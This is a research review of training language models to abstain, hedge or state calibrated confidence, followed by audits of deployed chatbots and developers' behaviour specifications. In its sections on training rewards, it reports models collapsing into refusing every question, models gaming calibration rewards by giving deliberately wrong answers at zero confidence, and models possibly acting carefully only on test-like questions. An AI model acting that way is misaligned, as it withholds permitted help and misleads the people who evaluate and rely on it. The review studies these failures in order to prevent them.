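The penalty of 1 was worthwhile because it removed about five errors for each right answer lost. Raising it to 10 removed only 3.5 more errors per 100 problems and lost 25 more right answers, or about seven for each error removed. The higher penalty is still better for a reader who gains 1 point from a right answer and loses 10 from an error. Per 100 problems, such a reader would score about 35 points with the model trained on the penalty of 10, 25 with the one trained on the penalty of 1, and −25 with the model that never abstains.

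A developer would prefer one model that adjusts to each reader's penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by varying the penalty and stating it in each problem. From the lowest penalty to the highest, this model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models.

They also treated abstention as a reason to ask another model. The strictest model tried each maths problem first and passed any it declined to the next strictest. A chain of four models got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, nearly the same as the penalty-1 model on its own. Deferral adds little when no model in the chain knows much more than the others. The chain still gives the reader a kind of hedge, because an answer from the strictest model is more reliable than one from the last.

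Asking the same model again had a larger effect on the puzzles. With up to 64 attempts, the penalty-1 model's share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and its abstention rate fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, so errors rose from about 3% to about 7%. A user who repeats a question until a chatbot answers may therefore gain more right answers than wrong ones, but loses some of the protection against wrong answers that abstention offered.

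In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a penalty of 1 for wrong answers to factual questions. They trained models on the CRAG question set, then tested them on it and three other sets. The table shows averages across the four sets for Llama 3.1 8B, with and without retrieved documents.

| Documents | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | None, only a prompt | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
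| No | Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| No | TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | None, only a prompt | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Reward for right answers only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without documents, the model trained with TruthRL gave more than seven fewer wrong answers for each right answer it lost, compared with a model trained only to give right answers. The ratio was this high partly because the comparison model was wrong most of the time. Even after TruthRL, about 40% of the answers the model attempted without documents were wrong, so a reader who needs at least 75% of answers to be right could not rely on them.

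A model can learn to abstain selectively because the training method samples several replies to each question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. An abstention earns zero, so when wrong answers outnumber right ones, it scores above the average and becomes more likely. When right answers outnumber wrong ones, it scores below the average and becomes less likely.

TruthRL's effect carried over to school maths problems, which were not in the training data. The share of right answers rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%, and errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. An older method, R-Tuning, labels every question the model repeatedly fails with "I don't know" and trains the model to copy those labels. The resulting model abstained on 91% of the maths problems and got 2% right.

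### Learning to refuse everything

A reward that permits abstention can also produce a useless model. With a penalty of 20, Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model declined every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after 80 training steps, but this fell to 10% by step 300.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically why a model may get stuck abstaining, in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. If a model answers with probability a, the push that training gives to this decision is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore gets almost no push to start again, even on questions it could answer correctly. Developers usually count on the penalty for departing from the model's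 original behaviour to pull it back, but that pull shrinks by the same factor.

The collapse also requires that always answering lose points on average, and that the model use shared parts to decide whether to answer different questions, so that losses on hard questions also discourage answers to easy ones. The puzzle results fit this account. A model that solves 84% of the puzzles loses points by always answering once the penalty exceeds about 5, and the collapse appeared at penalties of 10 and 20. A developer could easily miss it, because the average reward rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering, which looks like progress.

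Che and colleagues found that within ten training steps, models stopped answering questions they could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model later recovered, as the theory allows.

The size of the penalty for a wrong answer can also have no effect, because many training methods divide each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. If one of eight replies is an answer and the other seven abstain, the answer's adjusted reward is +2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whatever penalty the developer chose. In that case, a developer who set a penalty of 9, for a 90% confidence threshold, would be training the model towards a 50% threshold.

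Evidence is mixed on whether developers can control the answer rate through the reward. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5, Llama's abstention rate on CRAG rose from 15% to 34%. But when Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, 2026) retrained TruthRL with the same three rewards on other question sets, the answer rate varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set.

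A bad grader can also cause a collapse. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with simple matching rules, the trained model answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and almost none correctly. Matching rules can reject correct answers because of their wording, which makes answering less rewarding than it should be. In a review of 150 automatically graded replies, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* found 40 valid answers that exact matching had marked wrong.

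### Scoring the stated probability

Che and colleagues recommend removing the choice to abstain from training. The model answers every question and states its confidence, and the developer applies a threshold only after training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already tested a suitable reward, which they call RLCR. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

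c − (q − c)²

The reward is one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty. The table shows the reward at two levels of stated confidence, and the expected reward if the answer is actually 60% likely to be right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward at a 60% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |

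If a model has a 60% chance of being right, claiming 90% instead of 60% raises its score by 0.15 when it is right and lowers it by 0.45 when it is wrong, so exaggerating lowers its score by 0.09 on average.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. In a separate run, they trained it on maths. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

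| Trained on | Tested on | Reward | Right | Calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Right answers only | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | Right answers only | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |
| Maths | Maths | Right answers only | 72.9% | 26 | 0.47 |
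| Maths | Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 10 | 0.67 |
| Maths | Five other sets | Right answers only | 52.5% | 49 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Five other sets | RLCR | 50.9% | 25 | 0.60 |

RLCR reduced accuracy almost not at all and made the stated confidence far more useful. But on unfamiliar questions the stated confidence was still off by more than 20 points, and its AUROC was 0.60 to 0.68, so a developer who used it to withhold doubtful answers would also withhold many correct ones. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

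The reward affected calibration more than prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty did. Such prompting reduced the calibration error of the model trained only for right answers from 46 points to 39 on the six other sets. In the maths experiment, training on written examples of this analysis before RLCR improved calibration further, but accuracy on the five other sets dropped to 43.8%.

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) applies a logarithmic score to the model's confidence, q, in an answer it has already given. A right answer scores ln q and a wrong one scores ln(1 − q), so an error scores −0.9 at 60% confidence, −2.3 at 90% and −4.6 at 99%. This penalizes near-certain errors much more than RLCR does. The method is designed to improve only the model's confidence, not its answers.

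If training can change a model's answers as well as its stated confidence, rewarding calibration alone can teach the model to give deliberately wrong answers at 0% confidence. Adding a point for right answers does not solve this under the logarithmic score. A model that states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an expected score of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores 0. RLCR avoids the problem because its confidence penalty never exceeds the point for a right answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) demonstrated such gaming of confidence rewards on practical datasets.

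### One reward for every threshold

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewards for abstention and rewards for stated confidence are closely related. The paper's goal is behavioral calibration, which means that a model answers when its chance of being right exceeds the reader's threshold and abstains otherwise.

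They first stated a random threshold in each question and penalized errors according to it. This failed in much the same way as Mohamadi and colleagues' experiment with a varying penalty. The model's abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold, and the model declined to answer too often even when the threshold was zero.

Wu and colleagues then had the model state its confidence with each answer and calculated the score it would have received at every possible threshold. The average of these scores, with all thresholds equally likely, equals the RLCR reward. So a developer who uses RLCR trains for all readers' thresholds at once and doesn't have to choose a single penalty. Giving more weight to very low and very high thresholds produces a score close to the logarithmic score.

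Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on maths. On 100 very hard problems, it got 39.5% right with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 36.1% and 0.79 after ordinary training. GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems but was worse at recognizing its own errors, with an AUROC of 0.71.

Wu and colleagues also tested the maths-trained model on SimpleQA, where it answered only 6% of questions correctly. Training raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70, which they take as proof that calibration is a skill separate from knowledge. The model's better ranking of correct answers above wrong ones supports that to some extent, but its stated confidence was still off by about 46 percentage points, down from 82. A reader who took that confidence literally would have trusted far too many false answers.

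Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two rewards on maths. They trained one model with an RLCR-style reward and applied a threshold to its stated confidence. This model matched Reinforced Hesitation when errors carried no penalty, but scored lower whenever they did. Training for all thresholds at once may therefore reduce performance somewhat at any particular one.

### Leaving the decision to a separate selector

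A developer can also let the model answer everything and use a separate selector to decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* compared this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. The selector was a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on right and wrong answers to 2,000 trivia questions to judge whether a proposed answer is right. The table averages results at thresholds of 65% and 85%. Neither the selector nor the models were trained on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions.

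| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong, of those | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong, of those |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Highest-scoring form of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Model's own assessment, recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

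On TriviaQA, the selector showed more answers than the recalibrated filter and made fewer errors. Reinforcement learning did much better than the prompt, but repeated runs of the same method varied too much to show which of the four versions worked best. Reinforcement learning also had only 504 training questions, so its comparison with the selector is not equal.

On NQ-Open, all of the methods scored below a model that declines every question. The selector's AUROC there was 0.79, well above the original model's 0.65. The selector still ranked well on the new questions, but the cut-offs the researchers had set with TriviaQA did not work on them.

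Zhang and colleagues asked whether training a model to abstain makes it better at choosing when to abstain. A model can make fewer errors at a given answer rate either by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold. To separate these effects, they compared TruthRL with the model it started from. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. When they instead used repeated sampling to find and withhold the original model's least consistent answers, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong. TruthRL was no better than this method at choosing what to withhold, so its advantage came from better answers.

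Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a simpler method. They trained a model only to give right answers, then used a probe of its internal activity to choose which answers to show. They tested this on three models and three question sets, and compared it with each method that trains abstention at the same answer rate. The table gives the average share of shown answers that were wrong.

| Method trained to abstain | Its errors | Errors with accuracy training and a probe |
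| --- | --- | --- |
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention scores 0 | 26.9% | 26.0% |
| UCPO, a newer form of reinforcement learning | 32.0% | 22.6% |

The advantage over TruthRL is small and depends on the model. With Qwen3-8B, the simpler method had an error rate about 5 points lower, averaged over three versions of TruthRL, but with the two other models it was 0.3 points higher. The stronger argument for the simpler method is that its threshold can be changed without retraining. A hospital, for example, could raise it for drug doses and lower it for general questions. The developer could also show the selector's score beside every answer, using the same component to hedge instead of abstain.

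The two steps are not completely independent, because training for accuracy often weakened the model's own signs of confidence, especially in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe still worked because the researchers refitted it afterwards on answers they had already marked right or wrong.

### Training without an answer key

Every reward and selector described so far depends on someone knowing which answers are right, so a developer can't apply any of them directly to questions about an unstudied drug dose. Developers usually train on checkable questions instead and hope the model behaves the same way on uncheckable ones. The evidence is moderately encouraging. RLCR, behavioral calibration and the learned selector all improved the ranking of answers on unfamiliar questions, but the probabilities and cut-offs were often badly off.

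Those unfamiliar questions also had short, known answers, since otherwise nobody could have scored the test. This makes them more like the training questions than a rare medical case is. A model might learn to be careful only with questions that look like exam questions. It would then do well on every test a developer could run, and the developer could not see how it behaved elsewhere.

Training can improve a model's confidence estimates even when only some of its claims can be checked. Wu and colleagues trained a model to attach a confidence to each step of a maths solution, although they knew only whether the final answer was right. They treated the lowest step confidence as the confidence in the whole solution and scored it against the final answer. With GPT-5 judging the steps, AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct steps from incorrect ones, rose from 0.62 to 0.79.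 Multiplying the confidences worked less well, because ten steps at 80% give an overall confidence of 11%, which may be accurate for a wrong solution even though every step looks reliable. Using the lowest confidence also has a flaw, because the model gets the same reward if it assigns the low confidence to a harmless step and leaves the faulty one at 95%.

**Self-assessment** needs even fewer known answers. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) asked Gemini 1.0 models whether their own answers were true and converted the probability of "true" into a phrase such as "highly unlikely". They then trained the models on answers with those phrases attached. Removing wrong answers from the training data made no significant difference. They needed known answers only to correct the self-assessments, using 2,000 questions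 for one set and 1,000 for another. The trained models' hedges were well calibrated on new questions from those sets.

The method failed on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Chaudhry and colleagues could tell from the answer key that the self-assessments were poor even after correction, so they left that dataset out of the training. A developer working with uncheckable claims would not know which subjects to leave out, and training on subjects where the self-assessments are poor would teach the model to state its misconceptions confidently.

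**Agreement among repeated answers** can be measured without an answer key and is a useful signal in existing models. Wei and colleagues found that taking the most common of several replies reduced errors and increased abstention before any training. Zhang and colleagues found that withholding an accuracy-trained model's inconsistent answers worked about as well as TruthRL on average.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with its other replies is risky, however, because it can earn full points by giving the same wrong answer every time. Consistency would then no longer help separate correct answers from errors, since both would be equally consistent. Chandna and colleagues trained a model on shortened passages, and it ended up giving the same letter nearly every time, which suggests that a model can easily become this uniform.

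Rewarding a model for matching its hedges to its consistency is safer, because a model whose answers vary can still earn the full reward if its hedges reflect the variation. But if training can change the answers as well as the hedges, a model can again succeed by giving the same answer to a question every time and never hedging. Eikema and colleagues prevented this by setting the hedges before training, though the model still doesn't hedge errors it makes consistently.

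Consistency checks on forecasts, like those of Paleka and Sudhir, are useful for comparing forecasters because the scores correlate with later accuracy. They would be much less trustworthy as a training reward, because a model could pass many of them without any knowledge of the world. It could give each candidate in a two-way race 50%, or invent one detailed future and assign 100% to everything in it and 0% to everything else. A trainer could use the checks to remove contradictions, but would need real outcomes to reward accuracy.

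**Forecasts that have since resolved** supply those outcomes. A developer can score them with the RLCR reward or any other proper scoring rule. To avoid waiting for results, the developer can use events that have already happened but came after the model's training data ended. The model must have no access to later news, or training will reward it for finding the result instead of forecasting it. If the model can choose which questions to answer, it can also raise its score by choosing easy ones.

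Outcomes provide a noisy training signal. Suppose events in some category happen 70% of the time. A model that forecasts 70% has an average Brier penalty only 0.01 lower than one that forecasts 60%, and it would take more than 300 such forecasts to distinguish that difference clearly from chance. Rare disasters provide too few cases. The simulated worlds of Lee and colleagues could supply more, but what a model learned from them would still have to transfer to the real world.

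Scoring single answers also does not measure how hedges work in longer texts, where a reader has to combine several doubtful claims. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model to write passages that express its confidence in words or numbers. A reader uses each passage to give probabilities for the answers to related questions, and the model's reward is higher when those probabilities are accurate. According to Chaudhry and colleagues, the method first bases hedges on how consistent the model's long answers are, then adds reinforcement learning. Llama 2 7B trained this way was better calibrated than versions tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate.

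This reward comes closest to the purpose of a hedge, but someone still has to know the answers to the reader's questions. For questions about the future, that means waiting for the outcome. The model could also omit a doubtful claim, or leave it unhedged, if the questions are unlikely to cover it. If another language model plays the reader during training, the writer may learn phrases that work on that model but not on people. With a simulated reader that takes every "I'm not sure" literally, training would reward hedges that many human readers ignored in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

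## What deployed chatbots do and what their developers ask for

In a training experiment, researchers change the reward and keep most other things the same. Developers of public chatbots change the model, its search tools and its instructions together, so auditors can record what users receive but can seldom tell which change caused it.

### When chatbots stopped declining

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims that are spreading online. It usually picks ten claims and puts each to every chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. A chatbot can debunk the claim, repeat it or give no answer. The table compares the results for ten chatbots from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The first and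 last rows can be calculated from the other two.

| Result | August 2024 | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the claim, of those answered | 26% | 35% |

Chatbots answered more often, and both right and wrong answers became more common. Suppose a reader believes every answer and gains 1 point from a right one. If an error loses 1 point, the reader's score per 100 replies barely changed, from 33 to 30. If an error loses 3, it fell from −3 to −40. The chatbots of 2025 were better only for readers willing to accept an answer with less than about a 45% chance of being right.

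NewsGuard has also published a "fail rate", which adds non-answers to repeated falsehoods. NewsGuard (2025) put it at 40% for 11 chatbots in June 2025. The fail rate fell from 49% to 35% between the two Augusts, while the share of falsehoods nearly doubled. A developer who wanted a lower fail rate would have had a reason to stop the chatbot from declining to answer, just as with right-or-wrong grading.

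The whole increase in errors could come from the extra answers. If the chatbots handled the prompts they already answered exactly as before, the totals would only require them to be right on 45% of the prompts they used to decline. The totals therefore don't show that the chatbots got worse at recognising falsehoods.

Perplexity's results don't fit that explanation. According to The Decoder, it debunked every claim in August 2024, so it had no non-answers to turn into answers, yet a year later it repeated false claims almost half the time. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers also gave chatbots access to the web in the same period, which made them more accurate on some prompts but led them to spread misinformation on others. Russian propaganda networks were also publishing material aimed at chatbots.

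NewsGuard also changes the claims it tests from one audit to the next. Those in the June 2025 audit came from fast-moving events, when reliable reports were often scarce or late. Chance also affects the results, because each chatbot gets only 30 prompts. In August 2025, Claude had the lowest error rate, at 10% (three replies), and Gemini had the next lowest, at 16.67% (five replies).

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of just over 28% for January 2026, across 11 chatbots and ten claims. That is lower than in August 2025, but the fall could come from better models, better search results or easier claims. An auditor would have to put the same prompts to the same model with and without search to separate these causes. To find out what is lost when the model declines to answer, the auditor would also have to make it guess, as Zong and colleagues did.

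Few audits count hedges, but NewsGuard's 2024 test of chatbots on Russian disinformation did. *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, summarises the results. Ten chatbots received 57 prompts each. They debunked the false narrative 245 times, refused 144 times, repeated it without a disclaimer 152 times and repeated it with one 29 times, so only 16% of the repeated falsehoods carried a disclaimer. The summary counts refusals with debunks, as replies without misinformation, whereas the fail rate counts them with falsehoods.

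Whether declining to answer protects a user depends on where the user looks next. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test with NewsGuard that compared how chatbots and search engines handled false narratives. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the narrative at all, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The chatbots failed less often. If a chatbot declines to answer a question about claims of this kind, the user may get worse information from a search engine, though a page of links makes it easier to compare sources.

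### News questions

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested chatbots with ordinary news questions rather than false claims for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the replies. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the figure rises to 81% when minor problems are included.

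Contrary to NewsGuard's trend, the chatbots here made fewer serious mistakes than before, while answering slightly more often. The BBC's earlier study, published in February 2025, found significant problems in 51% of replies, compared with 37% for the BBC's questions in the new one. Refusals fell from about 3% of questions to 0.5%.

The two trends are compatible because the refusal rate was only 3%. Even if every refusal had become a wrong answer, that would have added about three wrong answers per 100 questions, which an improvement elsewhere could easily offset. In NewsGuard's audits, by contrast, nearly a third of the replies were non-answers that could become wrong answers.

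The most common significant problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of replies. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its replies, while the other three chatbots were all below 25%. A reader who can't judge an answer may try to check its source instead. A wrong attribution prevents this and makes the answer look better supported than it is. In a companion toolkit, the EBU and BBC list both refusing legitimate news questions and an over-confident tone as faults, so a chatbot couldn't avoid faults just by declining every question.

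The question of which article an excerpt came from has a definite right answer, so over-confidence is easy to see. In *AI Search Has A Citation Problem* (2025), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools 200 excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. ChatGPT Search, the only tool that answered all 200 queries, was completely right on 28% and completely wrong on 57%. Perplexity was wrong on 37%. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) repeats some of the Tow Center's figures.

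ChatGPT expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies. Even if all 15 were completely wrong, at least 99 other completely wrong replies came with no warning. Copilot declined more queries than it answered. When it declines, a reader who can paste the excerpt into a search engine loses a minute or so. The test shows only how these versions of the tools behaved, and they are now well over a year old.

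For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. They scored the replies to 22 questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. These questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

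Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Those last answers needed to say where the rule applies. Adding "I think" would not fix them, because a chatbot could be rightly certain of the English rule and still mislead someone in Scotland.

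Repeating questions daily also shows users when a chatbot's answers change, which someone who asks once and sees a confident answer can't know. Full Fact's transparency score is less useful for comparing hedging with abstention, because it combines communicating uncertainty with citing sources, acknowledging limitations and distinguishing fact from opinion. A chatbot might cite sources well but never say that it is unsure.

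### Disappearing medical disclaimers

Chatbots have almost stopped adding disclaimers to medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou tested successive models on medical questions and images. The share of answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models. For images such as mammograms, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

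This is a change in wording, and it is unclear how much information readers lost. A typical disclaimer warns that the chatbot is not a doctor, which doesn't help readers tell its good answers from its bad ones. It might still prompt a reader to ask a pharmacist, as the randomly placed hedges in the experiment by Kim and colleagues prompted people to search. Newer models also tend to answer more questions correctly, so some of the old warnings may be less necessary. The study didn't test what readers did without the warnings.

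### OpenAI's ranking of answers

OpenAI publishes its intentions in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the version dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) ranks five outcomes, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The first version, from May 2024, had the same order. The order settles what the model should do when it is certain. If it is certain of an answer, it should give it plainly, and if it is certain that its best guess is wrong, it should give no answer. The order also ranks a right answer lower when it is hedged, so adding a warning to every answer would make the right ones worse by this standard.

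OpenAI's ranking alone doesn't determine what a model should do in the hard cases, which lie in between. The table shows three invented sets of scores that all follow the ranking and give 0 for not answering. The last three columns are for a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Confident right | Hedged right | Hedged wrong | Confident wrong | Expected score, plain | Expected score, hedged | Best policy |
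| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −1 | +0.20 | −0.14 | Answer plainly |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −1 | +0.20 | +0.28 | Hedge |
| 1 | 0.8 | −2 | −5 | −1.40 | −0.32 | Give no answer |

In the first row, the hedge discourages readers from accepting right answers and hardly protects them from wrong ones. In the second, it works much better. In the third, errors are so harmful that even a good hedge isn't enough. To choose between the rows, a developer would have to know how readers react to hedges and how much an error harms them.

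OpenAI's rule of thumb is that the model should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence the user's behaviour, taking into account how unsure it is and how much harm a wrong answer could do. This resembles the decision theory of hedging, in which a hedge has value only if it can change what someone does. When the stakes are high, OpenAI asks for more caution and more explicit expressions of uncertainty, but it does not give a probability below which the model should withhold the answer. A model that followed the rule would therefore tell a doctor asking about cefepime clearly that it was unsure, but it might or might not give a dose.

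The worked examples are more informative about the choice between hedging and abstaining.

| Request | Reply that OpenAI accepts | Replies that OpenAI rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why one company wants to buy another, when neither has confirmed it | Reported and possible reasons, with a note that neither company has confirmed them | Reasons stated as fact; a reply that only calls the matter hard to know |
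| What a pill is for, from a blurred photograph of the bottle | A request for the name of the drug | A guess that it is ibuprofen; a flat refusal |
| The MD5 hash (a string of characters computed from a text) of an unusual word | An admission of doubt, with advice to use a dedicated tool | A wrong hash, with or without a hedge |
| How many species of large animal died out in the last ice age | "Over 100", or a range | Exactly 127 |

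OpenAI wants the model to defer rather than make a hedged guess when a person or a tool can supply the answer, as in the pill and hash examples. The takeover example is the closest to an uncheckable claim, since only the companies know their motives. There OpenAI wants a hedged answer and treats pure abstention as a violation. That seems right when several partial explanations are useful and a wrong one does little harm, but it doesn't follow that a model should guess at a dose nobody has studied.

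The examples also do not follow the ranking exactly. On a hard maths problem, OpenAI marks two replies as having "minor issues". One admits failure after several attempts, and the other gives a wrong solution but points out a doubtful assumption. The ranking puts the first above the second. A reply that says only that the problem is too hard counts as a violation, and so does a confident wrong solution. OpenAI therefore judges "no answer" replies very differently depending on whether the model tried.

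By default, OpenAI wants its models to express doubt in ordinary language, such as "I think" or "I'm not sure", and to give percentages only when the user or developer asks for them. The evidence on this choice is mixed. In tests by Tao and colleagues, the numbers GPT-5 stated were a better guide to its errors than its wording was, but the people Warren and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what a percentage meant. OpenAI's sample phrases are mostly in the first person, the form that worked better in an experiment by Kim and colleagues.

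Training can easily work against OpenAI's ranking. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested usually scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged one, the opposite of their order at the bottom of the ranking. Those were public reward models, so the result doesn't show what OpenAI's own training rewards.

### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It introduced them in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. This is a reason for a model to disclose doubt, but it doesn't settle whether the model should hedge a guess or admit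 that it has no answer.

OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. It now also wants the model to approach questions objectively, and not to adopt a perspective merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. A model that treats hedging as a matter of style might learn to leave out its doubts for a user who has always preferred short, confident answers. It would fit the five values better to treat hedging as part of honesty, which means shortening the answer but keeping the doubt. However, user feedback may well reward leaving the doubt out.

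In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, expressing uncertainty had the authority of a "guideline", which context can override without an explicit instruction, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Deciding how to answer an important question with a 60% chance of being right is one such case.

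### Anthropic and Google

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and to avoid conveying a belief with more or less confidence than Claude has. The second request is close to what Yona and colleagues call faithful uncertainty. Anthropic also asks Claude to be calibrated.

Anthropic considers excessive caution harmful. It does not assume an unhelpful reply is safe, and it objects to needless caveats and vague answers. This counts against abstaining on every doubtful question or hedging every answer, but Anthropic leaves Claude to judge when to do either. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, but the practical difference may be small for uncertain answers, since neither company sets a confidence threshold.

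Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app set a narrower rule, that Gemini should not produce factual inaccuracies that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. A model could comply by learning more, hedging or declining to answer, and the rule does not specify which.

Chatbots' behaviour does not fully match these aims. Claude hedged every reply in the dosing study by Hambrick and colleagues, so a doctor could not use the hedges to spot the bad replies. But the study was done in 2025, before Anthropic published the constitution, so it can't show whether Claude now follows that document.

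### Measuring whether models comply

OpenAI has tested its models against its own rules, the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 short test conversations, each with a note on what would count as compliance, to cover 225 points in the spec. A version of GPT-5 then graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

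| Model | Compliant replies |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The models from GPT-5 onwards did better than the earlier ones, including on honesty and transparency. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such cases occur. There are on average fewer than three prompts per point. Some of the older models' failures also reflect rules that OpenAI changed after training those models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI said its models do not yet fully follow the October 2026 revision.

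This method is particularly weak at assessing hedging because the grader sees only one reply to each conversation. The grader can notice that a wrong answer lacks a warning, or that a reply declines a question it should attempt. But the grader can't tell from one reply whether "I think" reflects the model's actual doubt, so a model that merely imitated hedging could score well.

In a 2025 factual test comparing gpt-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini, OpenAI counted errors and abstentions separately but did not count hedged answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists factuality, coding and computer use among the strengths of the company's newest family of models. A model can become more factual by knowing more or by attempting fewer answers, and readers who can't check an answer need to know which of these happened.

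A fuller report would give, for each kind of question, the share of answers that were plain, hedged or withheld, and how often the plain and hedged ones were right. It would also show how consistent the model's answers were, which outsiders can measure without an answer key. Full Fact's ten weeks of daily replies are close to the data outsiders would need, provided they allow for answers that changed because the facts changed.
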